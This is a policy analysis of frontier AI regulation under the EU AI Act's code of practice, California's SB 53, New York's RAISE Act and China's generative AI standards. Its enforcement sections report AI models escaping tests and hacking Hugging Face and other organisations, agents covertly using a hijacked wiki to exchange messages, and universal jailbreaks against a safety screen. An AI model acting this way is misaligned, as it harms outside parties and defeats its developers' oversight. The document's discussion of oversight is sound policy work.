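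The record is weakest on mitigation. Biden's order asked for a description of safeguards, and Trump's review gives officials a chance to examine models. The export letter forced a mitigation by making a model unavailable, which prevented its misuse, but it set no standard for Anthropic to meet. The administration has since continued with self-regulation in the September 2026 accord, according to Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*.

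A statute would not automatically do better, because lawmakers can also require only disclosure. But only Congress can give a federal agency lasting power to hold back any developer's model until it meets a published limit. Such a law could work as quickly as the June letter by letting the agency suspend a model immediately, provided the agency had to give its reasons and state which test result would end the suspension.

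## The EU AI Act and its code of practice

The European Union already has a law similar to the one Congress has not passed. Its AI Act, adopted in 2024, requires developers of the most capable models to reduce the risks those models create. The European Commission, the EU's executive, can fine a developer that fails to do so and, in extreme cases, take its model off the market. But the Act does not limit how much risk a model may pose. Independent experts wrote a code of practice that supplies much of the missing detail, but it also lets each developer set that limit.

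### Which models qualify, and what Article 55 requires

The Act regulates many uses of AI, such as software that screens job applicants. Separate rules cover general-purpose models, and the strictest apply only to models with "systemic risk". The Future of Life Institute's annotated *Article 55* defines this as a risk specific to the most powerful capabilities of such models. The risk must significantly affect the EU market, because of the model's reach or because of harm to health, safety, security, rights or society, and it must be able to spread widely through products built on the model.

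That definition is hard to apply, so the Act also presumes a systemic risk in any model trained with more than 10²⁵ computing operations. According to the law firm Taylor Wessing, a developer whose model exceeds this threshold can try to persuade the Commission that the model's particular characteristics rule out such a risk. The threshold is a tenth of the one in Biden's executive order, and GPT-4 would exceed it on the usual estimate of its training compute.

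The experts who led the drafting of the code's safety chapter assumed that these duties would cover only 5 to 15 companies. In a statement published with the text in Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, they warned that hundreds of models might pass the 10²⁵ threshold within a few years. They urged the Commission to update the threshold and consider tests based on what a model can do. Otherwise, rules written for the leading developers would also apply to companies well behind them.

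CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, lists four duties in Article 55 for developers of these models:

- Evaluate the model to identify and mitigate systemic risks, which includes attacking it as an adversary would.
- Assess and mitigate possible systemic risks.
- Track serious incidents and report them.
- Protect the model and the equipment it runs on against digital and physical attack.

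Unlike the American measures of 2023, Article 55 requires developers of covered models to mitigate risks. They must "assess and mitigate possible systemic risks at Union level", according to the text in activeMind.legal's *Article 55*, including risks from a model's development, sale and use. If Heron had been a covered model, its developer would have broken the law by selling it without a guard. Neither the White House promises nor Biden's order ruled out such a sale.

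Article 55 does not specify how much mitigation is enough. Heron's first guard lowered the estimate from 200 attacks a year to 40, which is certainly mitigation, but the article contains no number that a court could use to decide whether 40 is too many.

### The safety chapter, step by step

The Commission published the code on 10 July 2025. It has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security, but only the safety and security chapter concerns systemic risk. Signatories commit to a "state-of-the-art" safety framework, which must be in place within four weeks of notifying the Commission of a covered model and at least two weeks before that model goes on the market. They then follow the framework to carry out a full assessment of each model before release.

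Heron's developer would first identify the risks. The chapter lists four that every signatory must consider: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. The developer must also look for others, and it could not leave out ransomware just because it expected a bad result.

The developer analyses each risk by combining tests of the model with other evidence and estimating how likely and how severe the harm would be. Testers have to give the model as much help as a realistic attacker would, which addresses the warning from Ziosi and colleagues about weak tests. Independent evaluators normally test the model too. A developer can go without them if it searched early and found nobody qualified, or if the model is no more dangerous than one that has already been through the process.

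The developer then decides whether the risk is acceptable, usually by using tiers, which are measurable levels of capability. In its framework, it must justify the tiers, outline the safeguards each one requires, and estimate when a future model will pass the highest tier reached so far. It must also state whether governments or other outsiders influence the decision to proceed. The developer has to allow a margin for error, and it promises to continue developing, selling or using the model only if it finds the risk acceptable.

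With the first guard, Heron would not meet its developer's limit of 20 attacks a year. The developer would have to add safeguards and repeat the assessment from the first step, rather than assume that the retrained guard worked. The new estimate of 12 attacks would pass if the margin of eight was enough to cover the uncertainty.

The chapter suggests safeguards, including filtering training data, screening requests and releasing the model in stages, and lets the developer choose among them. The safeguards must withstand deliberate attempts to defeat them. Separate measures protect the model's weights from theft, including by the company's own staff.

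Last, the developer reports to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these rules. The report on each model describes the tests and safeguards and explains why the developer considers the remaining risk acceptable. The developer does not need the office's approval to release a model.

Signatories must start some of this work much earlier, running lighter tests at set points throughout a model's life, such as after a certain amount of training or when more people gain access to it. Those tests would cover at least part of the three months when Heron's engineers used the model before it had a guard.

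### Who decides how much risk is acceptable

If Heron's developer had chosen a limit of 50 attacks a year instead of 20, the first guard would have been good enough, and the developer could have released the model at 40 attacks a year. The chapter does not forbid such a limit. Unlike the Seoul pledge, it requires the company to explain its criteria to a regulator, but the company still writes them.

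The AI Office could object that a limit of 50 falls short of the state of the art. That argument would be easier to make if other developers had published stricter limits, but SaferAI's review found that companies rarely state how much harm they would accept.

In February 2026, Anthropic, which had already signed the code, gave up its promise to hold back dangerous models regardless of what its rivals did. The change affected the company's own policy, not its duties under Article 55. But signing the code had not stopped Anthropic from loosening the document that explains how it manages risk, and the Commission would not have the power to enforce the Act for another six months.

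### A voluntary code inside a binding law

Article 55 binds a developer whether or not it signs the code, but signing gives it an accepted way to prove that it complies. The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* offers signatories a lighter administrative burden and more legal certainty than proving compliance by other methods. Companies that don't sign must demonstrate compliance in some other way, according to the Commission's *General FAQ*.

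By September 2026, 21 companies had signed the whole code, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI, as well as smaller European firms far behind the frontier. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, so it has to show by other means that it meets the Act's rules on transparency and copyright. Companies that decline to sign don't get the legal certainty that signatories do, according to Reuters' *Musk's xAI to sign chapter on safety and security* (2025).

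Meta refused to sign, according to Outlook Business (2025). *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, an encyclopedia entry, lists Alibaba, Baidu and DeepSeek as other large companies that had not signed by January 2026, and none of them was on the Commission's September list. The refusals do less damage than they would to a purely voluntary pledge, because Article 55 still applies to any covered model these companies offer in the EU.

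IBM and Mistral have also signed the code. Both had promised in Seoul to publish a safety framework, but METR counted none from either company in 2025. The code requires a framework once a company has a model with systemic risk, and the AI Office can follow up if the company does not produce one.

### Timetable, fines and the simplification package

The duties applied to developers for a year before the Commission could punish anyone for breaking them. They took effect for new models on 2 August 2025, and the Commission's powers to demand information, inspect models or recall them began on 2 August 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). Models on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. In *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, Mätzler, who represents model providers,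 describes supervision during the first year as very cooperative.

Stan (2026) reported in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* that the maximum fine is 3% of a company's annual worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A developer with a turnover of €10 billion could pay up to €300 million. The Commission can also fine a company for refusing to take corrective measures or for supplying incomplete information.

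For a large developer, losing the European market could cost more than the fine. On 11 September 2026, Commission spokesperson Thomas Regnier told reporters that the Commission could require companies to reduce risks and, in extreme cases, "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models". According to *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (Cornelißen, 2026), the Commission had not previously raised a recall publicly in connection with particular incidents. A recall would work best against a model that runs on its developer's own computers. Once people have downloaded an open-weight model, the developer cannot retrieve the copies, even if ordered to.

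In November 2025 the Commission proposed a simplification package, the Digital Omnibus, which mainly affected other parts of the Act. Rules for high-risk uses such as hiring were due to apply in August 2026, but companies and public bodies now have until December 2027. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) gives that date for the fundamental rights assessments that some of them must carry out. Frontier developers got no delay, and the Commission's powers over them began on schedule.

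### The first four months of enforcement

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026. Every request covered a provider's general duties, and developers of models with systemic risk also had to answer questions on Article 55. The EU's technology commissioner, Henna Virkkunen, did not name the recipients. She told Euractiv that the office had not written to every developer because it had been in close contact with some of them for months (*L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*).

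In her questions on safety, Virkkunen asked what companies had found in their tests and how they prevented people, or an AI, from stealing a model. She also asked how much access they gave outside evaluators, what they did with the evaluators' recommendations, and how they monitored a model after release. More than 30 companies received separate questions about copyright.

That summer OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken out of a test and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Anthropic disclosed that a Claude model had reached the internet during testing and attacked three organisations. Both companies voluntarily gave the Commission documents. The AI Office found the documents insufficient and sent formal requests, according to *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026), which cites Euronews.

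In November the Commission asked both companies for more information. It wanted to know how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU, and how the companies had since changed their risk assessment, security and safety practices. It also asked about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor.

Bloomberg reported on 4 December that the Commission was preparing formal investigations of both companies, which could open that month or in January. Stanciuc (2026), in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*, quotes a spokesperson who said that the Commission had so far only requested information and was studying the answers. On 6 December neither company faced a formal case or a fine over the incidents. (The EU's action over xAI's chatbot Grok rests on a different law.)

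The Commission may not have jurisdiction over a model that escapes during testing. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) raised this question, and *The OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident*, by the European policy think tank cep, argues that the Act does not cover such a model. Article 2(8) excludes research, testing and development before a model goes on the market, and OpenAI said the model chiefly responsible for the Hugging Face attack was an internal one it had never released.

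People familiar with the Commission's thinking told Bloomberg that the incidents could still count as a failure to assess risks during internal research. Article 55 gives that reading some support, because it names development as a source of risk that companies must assess and mitigate. A court would have to reconcile this with the exemption. If it sided with cep, developers could be free of the duty to mitigate risks just when a model was new, poorly understood and running with few safeguards.

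The duty to report incidents has similar gaps. The Commission has confirmed that OpenAI filed a report after its agents took over a dormant German wiki and used it to exchange messages for two months, but would not say when it received the report. The code gives companies five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach and 15 to report serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment. The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki* notes that nobody had demonstrated any such harm in this case, so it is unclear which deadline applied, if any. Outside researchers found the agents before OpenAI announced anything. A company cannot promptly report an incident it has not noticed, and Article 55 does not reward companies for looking harder.

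### What developers changed

The October requests are the clearest evidence that the Act made a difference. OpenAI and Anthropic had already given the AI Office what they were willing to share. The Office found that inadequate and used a legal power to request more, and both companies replied. Their replies are not public, so outsiders cannot judge how much the requests added, but a regulator without that power would have had to accept the first set of documents or request more on a voluntary basis.

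That is a change in what companies tell a regulator, but there is much less evidence that the Act led them to reduce a risk. xAI replaced its draft safety framework with a full one in August 2025, the month the duties took effect and within weeks of signing the safety chapter. The timing suggests that the Act sped up the framework, although it was also overdue under the Seoul pledge. xAI broke the framework's limit on lying within a week.

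CSET considers the safety chapter a minimum standard that goes far beyond current industry practice. If so, signatories should have had to improve on what they were doing in 2025. But this compares the chapter's text with companies' usual practice and does not show that any of them went on to meet the standard. Signing is also weak evidence of change at companies such as Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, which already had similar frameworks.

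Secrecy makes the code's effect hard to measure. Signatories send their full frameworks and model reports to the AI Office but have to publish only summaries, and only where these help to assess or reduce a risk. The office may know which developers, if any, added safeguards because of the code. The Commission could resolve some of this uncertainty by publishing the answers to its November questions about changes in practice, with sensitive details protected.

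European customers have waited longer for some products or gone without them, but the best-known cases were due to other laws. Meta told Axios in July 2024 that it would not release its next models for both images and text in the EU because of the "unpredictable" regulatory environment. It was mainly unsure whether data protection law allowed it to train on Europeans' posts. Apple delayed several AI features that year, which it blamed on the EU's competition rules for large digital platforms. Neither company withheld a model because of an inability to meet Article 55, which did not yet apply.

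If a developer delayed a model's European release while it strengthened the safeguards, the Act would be working as intended. If it sold the same unprotected model everywhere else, Europeans would be somewhat safer, but an attacker abroad could still use the model against a European hospital. According to Cornelißen, the Commission declined in September to discuss which versions of the developers' models were available in the EU, which makes it harder to tell these two cases apart.

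### Cost, delay, paperwork and vague standards

In July 2025, leaders of more than 40 European companies, including Airbus, ASML and Mistral, complained of complex and overlapping rules and asked the Commission to suspend the Act's main duties for two years. The Commission refused at the time but later granted the delay only for high-risk uses. Mistral signed the code of practice even though it had joined the request for a delay.

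Defenders can reply that the safety duties were meant for a few large companies. The code allows simpler compliance for small firms, and developers do not have to repeat an assessment that is still valid. Companies that spend billions on training a model have little reason to object to the cost of testing it properly. This reply becomes weaker as cheaper computing brings more models over the threshold, a point the drafters made before the duties took effect.

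xAI said when it signed that parts of the Act and the code were "profoundly detrimental to innovation", and singled out the copyright rules, according to The Decoder's *Google agrees to sign the EU's General Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025). It nevertheless accepted the chapter on safety, so at least one sharp critic of the rules did not object mainly to the duties on severe risks. Google signed in full, while warning that parts of the Act could have unintended consequences.

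Meta's head of global affairs, Joel Kaplan, objected that the code created legal uncertainty and went well beyond the Act. He had a point about uncertainty, because much of the chapter depends on words such as "appropriate" and "acceptable", and a company cannot be sure in advance how the AI Office will interpret them. His second objection is less convincing. Article 55 already requires mitigation, so a detailed method for it is not an extra duty just because companies were not already following it. Meta was also free to propose its own method.

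The drafters avoided fixed rules because methods of testing and protecting models change quickly, and a safeguard that was adequate in 2025 might be useless a year later. They told signatories to interpret the code in light of its purpose, and they asked the Commission to review it about every two years. But rapid change is a better argument against fixing methods than against fixing results. The Commission could set an acceptable level of risk, as American aviation regulators do, and let developers choose how to meet it, although it would have to rely on much weaker estimates than those regulators have.

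Some critics think the Act is too gentle. In November 2026 a group of research and campaigning organisations, joined by two members of the European Parliament and Stuart Russell, wrote to EU leaders about its enforcement. Uuk reports that they pointed out that the most demanding duties depend on what developers declare about themselves. They wanted the EU to be able to check claims about computing power and test results, and to go beyond requests for information to evaluations, fines and removal from the market if necessary.

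Their concern is serious, because an office that can only read reports will reward companies for writing good ones. Regnier has said that incident reports "are not just a tick-box", and that companies must be precise about the measures they intend to take. Checking whether those measures work requires engineers. In July 2025 the drafters called for 100 staff in the AI Office's safety unit and 200 across all its work on the Act. They said the office was recruiting slowly, whereas Britain's AI Security Institute, which had no law to enforce, had hired experts from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind by seeking them out and paying well.

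The office has since appointed a lead scientific adviser to support its testing and opened a channel for whistleblowers, which the drafters had also recommended. An employee who knows a safeguard does not work can now report it directly to a body that can order a better one.

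## The frontier AI laws of California and New York

In 2024 California came close to adopting a law that was stricter in some ways than the EU's. Senate Bill 1047, by state senator Scott Wiener, would have forbidden developers to release a model that carried an unreasonable risk of catastrophe. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September 2024. Exactly a year later he signed SB 53, a milder bill also by Wiener (California Governor's Office, *Governor Newsom signs SB 53*, 2025). SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026 and requires large developers to publish and follow a safety framework, but lets them decide how strict it is.

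### What California gave up

SB 1047 would have applied to models that took more than 10²⁶ computing operations and over $100 million to train. Before training one, a developer would have needed a written safety protocol, protection against theft and a way to shut the model down completely. It would also have had to take reasonable care to prevent catastrophes such as a cyberattack causing $500 million of damage. Courts already use "reasonable care" to judge negligence, so a court, not the company, would ultimately have decided whether the safeguards were good enough.

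Newsom objected that the bill covered models based on their size and cost, although a small specialised model might be just as dangerous. He also said it could give the public a false sense of security. The industry had lobbied hard against the bill. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of frontier AI rules by a Washington think tank, calls the shutdown requirement one of the bill's most controversial parts. None of the later bills it examined in California, Illinois, Michigan or New York includes such a requirement.

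The two Californian bills compare as follows. The details of SB 53 come from the text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025).

| Subject | SB 1047, vetoed in 2024 | SB 53, in force since January 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic risk | Take reasonable care to prevent it; no release if the risk is unreasonable | Publish a framework for managing it, and follow that framework |
| Shutdown | Be able to shut the model down | No requirement |
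| Outside checks | Yearly audit | State how far outsiders took part in assessing risks |
| Serious incidents | Report within 72 hours | Report within 15 days, or 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger |
| Whistleblowers | Protected | Protected |
| Maximum penalty | 10% of the cost of the computing used to train the model, then 30%, if a breach caused harm or an imminent threat | $1 million per violation |

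SB 53's framework duty applies to companies that have trained, or started to train, a model above the same computing threshold and have annual revenue above $500 million. Each company must describe its approach to ten subjects, including its thresholds, its mitigations and the risks of using its own models internally. Unlike the Seoul pledge, the law does not require a company to promise that it will ever hold a model back.

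SB 53 is stricter about making companies follow their frameworks. A company must "write, implement, comply with" and publish its framework, and the attorney general can sue if it doesn't. No authority could have enforced the same document if it were only a Seoul pledge. The company can still change its framework, and it has 30 days after a material change to publish the new version and its reasons. It could therefore weaken a safeguard, release a model the next day and explain the change four weeks later.

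In SB 53's preamble, legislators acknowledged that they were building on what companies already did. They described published frameworks as an existing best practice among the major developers, and criticized only the inconsistent or insufficient reporting of some companies. It is therefore hard to credit SB 53 with the frameworks that Anthropic, Google and OpenAI had published years before.

### Incidents and whistleblowers

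Companies have to report fewer incidents than the table may suggest. A developer has to tell the state about the theft of a model's weights, or about losing control of a model, only if someone dies or is injured as a result. It has to report deception by a model even if no one is hurt, but only if the deception happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe.

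SB 53's disclosure and enforcement rules did not cover the July 2026 attack in which OpenAI's models hacked Hugging Face, according to a Politico report cited in *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026). OpenAI disclosed the attack anyway. In August the company, which had opposed SB 53, asked California to extend the law to models still in training or testing. Under its proposal, developers would have to monitor those models for conduct that could break through another organisation's security and expose its confidential information. That definition closely matches the Hugging Face attack, but it would not cover a model that sabotaged its own developer's research.

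SB 53 creates no inspectors, so the state depends heavily on employees to learn whether a company follows its framework. Staff who work on severe risks can report a breach, or a specific and substantial danger to the public, to the attorney general, federal authorities or their managers, and the developer may not punish them for it. If an employee sues for retaliation and shows that the report contributed to it, the company must prove that it would have acted the same way without the report. Large developers must also run an anonymous internal reporting channel and send monthly updates to anyone who uses it. Employees who don't work on severe risks must rely on California's older, general whistleblower law.

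### New York's RAISE Act

In June 2025, New York's legislature passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, a tougher bill than SB 53. It would have banned deploying a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, with penalties of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 on the understanding that legislators would amend it. The amendments removed the ban and cut the maximum penalties to $1 million and $3 million.

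The amended Act is similar to SB 53. Large developers must publish a framework, follow it and report serious incidents within 72 hours, compared with California's usual 15 days. The Act applies from 1 January 2027, so no company has had to comply yet. A new office in the state's Department of Financial Services, which supervises banks and insurers, will oversee developers and publish a yearly report. If well staffed, the office could do more than the fines to reveal whether companies follow their frameworks.

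CSIS notes that the RAISE Act lacks whistleblower protections and that legislators dropped its requirement for outside audits after fierce opposition. California also added an audit requirement to SB 53 in July 2025 but removed it before the final vote. Illinois has since approved a law requiring such audits.

### The first alleged breach

OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex on 5 February 2026, five weeks after SB 53 took effect. Within days the Midas Project accused the company of breaking the law by ignoring its own framework. OpenAI replied that it was confident it had complied (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*).

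Both sides relied on the same row of a table in OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025). The table lists dangerous capabilities, the harm each could cause and the safeguards OpenAI would need. The safeguards entry for "High" hacking ability requires protection against misalignment (a model acting against its developer's wishes) whenever OpenAI uses the model internally on a large scale, and it contains no exception. The neighbouring entry, on harms, lists the risk that a model might get past OpenAI's own controls "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to carry out a long series of harmful actions without human direction.

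OpenAI treated the new model as High because it had passed the company's thresholds on all three hacking tests. OpenAI based its defence on that phrase in its *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026), the safety report published with the model. It called the framework ambiguous and said it had no evidence that this model had long-range autonomy. It was already monitoring internal use of the model, but only by reviewing the model's actions after the fact, and it accepted that this would not be adequate if the safeguards were required. The alleged breach therefore depends almost entirely on how the table should be read.

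Nathan Calvin of Encode, an advocacy group, thought the wording was clear. He was not a neutral reader, since a California Legislature analysis lists Encode among the sponsors of SB 53. But *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, an April 2025 post on the forum LessWrong, had reached the same interpretation ten months before the dispute, though with a "probably".

Another part of the framework supports the critics. It lists "lack of autonomous capability" among the arguments OpenAI may use to show that it is protected against a misaligned model. On that reading, OpenAI should have assessed the model's autonomy, with evidence, in a report on its safeguards, instead of using the lack of autonomy as a reason to skip the report. The evidence would have been weak, because OpenAI had no robust test for autonomy. CAISI had seen the model still making progress on difficult hacking tasks after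 tens of hours, although CAISI's experts were directing the work.

OpenAI can reply that the table calls its safeguards "guidelines" and that each is meant to address the harm described beside it. If the harm requires autonomy, the safeguard arguably applies only to models that have it. The critics have the stronger argument, but a judge could reasonably side with OpenAI.

A judge would have difficulty applying SB 53. The law excuses a false statement about compliance if the statement was reasonable and made in good faith, but it does not excuse a failure to follow a framework. An honest misreading might therefore protect what OpenAI said about its conduct but not the conduct itself. The law also does not explain how to interpret an ambiguous framework. Even the framework's legal status has caused confusion. Nolan described OpenAI's commitments as legally binding in February but called the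 framework voluntary in July.

The attorney general's office told Fortune it was committed to enforcing the law but would not confirm or deny an investigation. A week later, Attorney General Rob Bonta said he was "beefing up" his staff's expertise in AI (The Star, *California builds AI oversight unit and presses on xAI investigation*, 2026). His known actions against OpenAI since then concern the Hugging Face attack. He announced a formal investigation in August and served a subpoena in late September (California Attorney General's Office, *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena*, 2026). In November he sued, blaming the attack on OpenAI's lack of safeguards (LAist, *California is suing OpenAI over its 'rogue' AI agent hack*, 2026).

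That attack also weakened OpenAI's defence for later models. Two of OpenAI's models had reportedly worked on their own for days (Nolan, 2026, *AI safety experts say OpenAI’s rogue models may mean the company has…*). Tyler Johnston, founder of the Midas Project, argued that this was plainly long-range autonomy and asked where the safeguards were. The attack doesn't prove that GPT-5.3-Codex had the same ability in February.

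### Can a company break a vague framework?

The critics had a plausible argument only because one entry in OpenAI's table was fairly specific. The framework's rule on misuse by outsiders is much looser. It requires safeguards to "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm, and OpenAI's leadership decides whether they do, on the advice of an internal safety group.

OpenAI hired testers to attack the program that screens the model's conversations for dangerous hacking requests. They searched earlier versions of the model for universal jailbreaks, which are single methods that defeat the screening across many different requests, and found six in 1,375 hours. In a separate exercise, testers found 132 cases that the program should have blocked but missed. Britain's AI Security Institute built a universal jailbreak in about ten hours. It worked on 78% of the forbidden requests in a test set,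 with up to 200 tries per request.

OpenAI decided not to delay the release over the six jailbreaks and promised to fix them. It said its other defences, such as suspending suspicious accounts, would still catch many attackers, which may well be right. But the company could have given the same answer without breaking its framework even if the results had been twice as bad.

Heron's framework, by contrast, set a minimum score for the guard. If the developer had released Heron with the first guard, California could have proved a breach from the test results alone. If the framework had required only "appropriate" safeguards, the state's lawyers would have had to argue about what was appropriate.

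Precise promises are therefore riskier under SB 53 than vague ones. The law may also discourage caution. OpenAI classified GPT-5.3-Codex as High to be safe, though it had no definitive proof that the model was that dangerous. If it had waited for proof, the critics could not have alleged a breach. A company's lawyers might advise it to classify its next borderline model one level lower.

### Ten minutes' income

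The Wall Street Journal put OpenAI's annualised revenue at about $50 billion at the end of November 2026, according to Fortune. That is about $95,000 a minute, so in ten and a half minutes the company takes in as much as the maximum fine for one violation. The smallest company subject to the framework duty, with revenue just over $500 million, takes in that much in less than a day.

Whether a fine deters a company depends on how it compares with the gain from breaking the rule. Suppose a company with OpenAI's revenue could avoid a breach by delaying a model for a week, and the delay would cost it 1% of that week's revenue, or about $9.6 million. If it expected a one-in-four chance of the maximum fine, the expected penalty would be $250,000. A company that cared only about money would release the model without the delay. To make the delay worthwhile, the state would have to charge the company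 with about 39 violations at once, each with the same chance of the maximum fine.

The state might be able to count several violations, since SB 53 doesn't define what counts as one. A lawyer could argue that each model, each unmet promise or even each day was a separate violation. Without a ruling, companies cannot know how much of that argument a court would accept.

New York's $3 million fine for repeat violations equals about half an hour of OpenAI's revenue. The EU's maximum fine of 3% of turnover would be $1.5 billion for a company of OpenAI's size, 1,500 times California's maximum. Under SB 1047, a harmful breach involving a model that cost $1 billion in computing power could have led to a $100 million fine.

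A company that breaks the law risks more than a fine. An investigation takes up executives' time and can force the company to hand over internal documents. A proven breach could also help private claimants. Courts can judge negligence by industry practice, as Wildeford notes, so a company that ignored its own published safeguard would be in a particularly awkward position. Damages would not be limited to $1 million, but the company would owe them only if someone was harmed and could prove that the missing safeguard caused it.

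The cost of reputational damage is harder to estimate. The February dispute brought OpenAI bad publicity, but the company did not withdraw the model or concede the point. It reacted far more strongly to the Hugging Face attack. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reports that by 18 August the company was rewriting its framework and had introduced new monitoring with a computing overhead of about 20%. For a company that spends billions on computing, that overhead could cost hundreds of times the maximum fine. OpenAI had another reason to act, because its next model, Astra, was approaching the framework's highest level of hacking risk.

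A $1 million fine alone is therefore unlikely to change a decision about a major release, but the threat of a public investigation might, especially at a company that sells to banks and governments. No case under SB 53 has yet shown how much that threat affects companies' decisions.

### Do pledges prepare the way for law?

Wildeford sees pledges as an early stage of regulation and cites the history of aviation in support. Early airlines adopted safety standards through their trade associations, and American regulators later built on those standards. Rules written before anyone has tried them can do harm, and he cites American environmental reviews that have delayed clean energy projects for years. Companies can show legislators that a practice works by testing it voluntarily.

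The history of SB 53 fits this account well. Developers wrote frameworks, promised governments in Seoul that they would keep publishing them, and then had to do so by law. CSIS finds the same pattern in other states, where bills that mirrored industry practice passed and the most demanding ones failed. It is less clear that pledges made the law stronger. They may have made it easier for legislators to require no more than current practice, since a law that copies it costs companies little and attracts less opposition.

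Wildeford also warns that companies can abandon a promise when it becomes inconvenient, as Google did in 2025 with its 2018 pledge not to build AI for weapons. A law that enforces companies' own promises gives them another reason to weaken or drop those promises, because a detailed promise can now lead to a lawsuit. The revisions made around the time SB 53 took effect lend some support to this concern.

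Anthropic's Frontier Compliance Framework is the best evidence. The company had endorsed SB 53, but according to Gallagher, it wrote the framework to satisfy the law instead of submitting its more detailed main policy. The law clearly prompted the new document, but it did not make Anthropic remove any safeguard, and a cautious lawyer would probably have advised any company to submit a less detailed document.

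Anthropic loosened its main policy in February 2026, eight weeks after the law took effect, but this is weaker evidence because Anthropic blamed its competitors' conduct and had already moved its legal duties to the other document. OpenAI's reinterpretation of its framework that month looks more like a response to legal risk, but OpenAI would have had a commercial reason to avoid the extra safeguards anyway. xAI exempted a coding model from its own limit on lying in August 2025, before Newsom signed SB 53, so companies read their promises narrowly with or without a law to enforce them.

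Both readings seem partly right. Pledges made it easier to pass a law, and the law then gave companies a reason to promise less. The second effect would matter much less if the law specified the minimum a framework must contain. Gallagher suggests following the model of American financial reporting, in which an expert nonprofit writes the accounting rules and a federal regulator oversees the nonprofit. Dean Ball, a policy analyst, thinks the lack of detail in SB 53 is arguably a strength, because the technology is changing too fast for officials to know which standards are best.

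As with the EU code, rapid change is a reason to let developers choose their methods, but the law should still specify results. California could require each developer to state a maximum failure rate for its safeguards in outside tests. It could also close the 30-day gap by making a company publish its reasons before a weaker version of its own rules takes effect. Staff, customers and the attorney general could then object before the company released a model under the weaker rules.

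## China's registration rules and safety standard for generative AI

The American and European laws let developers decide how often a safeguard may fail, while a Chinese standard sets minimum scores. A company that wants to launch a public chatbot in China must score its model on how often it gives unacceptable answers and how often it refuses forbidden questions. But the forbidden content is largely political or otherwise illegal speech, so a good score is weak evidence of whether the model could help someone build a weapon or could act against its developer's wishes.

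### Filing before launch

*中国人工智能监管法规全景解析* (解, 任 and 周, 2026), a law firm's overview of Chinese AI rules, traces the system back to March 2022. From then on, companies whose recommendation algorithms could sway public opinion had to file them with the state and carry out a security assessment. The Chinese central government's *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023) applied both duties to chatbots and image generators from 15 August 2023.

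The measures cover anyone who offers a generative AI service to the public in mainland China. They exempt companies and laboratories that develop or use a model without offering it to the public, so a developer could run a dangerous model internally without breaking the rules. Services must uphold "Core Socialist Values" and must not produce content that incites subversion, harms the nation's image, promotes terrorism or spreads obscenity. They must also avoid discrimination and respect privacy and intellectual property. A provider that discovers illegal output must stop it, retrain or otherwise correct the model, and tell the authorities.

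In *Political censorship in large language models originating from China*, Pan and Xu describe filing as government approval before release. Authorities can punish violations under China's cybersecurity and data laws. If those laws don't cover a violation, authorities can issue warnings, order corrections and suspend the service. They can also block a foreign service that breaks the rules.

Companies that build an app on another company's filed model go through a lighter local registration and must display the model's name and filing number. The Cyberspace Administration of China's *关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告（2026年9月至10月）* (2026) counts 1,245 filed services and 955 registered apps by 31 October 2026. Filed services had totalled 748 at the end of 2025, according to MLex's *China's generative AI registry expands as filings, registrations surge in 2025* (2026). Companies filed about 500 more in ten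 months, so the requirement has not stopped new services from entering the market. The regulator's notice does not include test scores or the number of applicants that failed.

### What a model has to score

The measures contain no pass rates. TC260, a government standards committee, set the criteria for the security assessment in February 2024 in *生成式人工智能服务安全基本要求* (2024). The State Administration for Market Regulation and the Standardization Administration of China then developed them into a national standard, *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025), which took effect on 1 November 2025.

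The national standard lists 31 risks. Eight concern content that violates socialist values, such as subversion and pornography, and nine concern discrimination. Another five are commercial offences such as revealing trade secrets, and seven are harms to other people's rights, including their health and privacy. The last two are inaccurate answers and unhelpful answers in sensitive services such as medicine.

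Developers prepare three banks of questions and update them at least monthly. The main bank has at least 2,000 questions covering all 31 risks. The other two have at least 500 each: one of questions the model should refuse, and one of questions about subjects such as Chinese history, religion and gender that it should answer. Assessors then take samples:

| What they check | Minimum sample | Result needed |
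|---|---|---|
| Each source of training data | No fixed size | At most 5% illegal or unhealthy content |
| Training data, read by people | 4,000 items of each type, such as text or images | At least 96% acceptable |
| Training data, checked by software | 10% of the data of each type | At least 98% acceptable |
| The model's answers | 1,000 questions | At least 90% free of all 31 risks |
| Questions the model should refuse | 300 questions | At least 95% refused |
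| Questions the model should answer | 300 questions | At most 5% refused |

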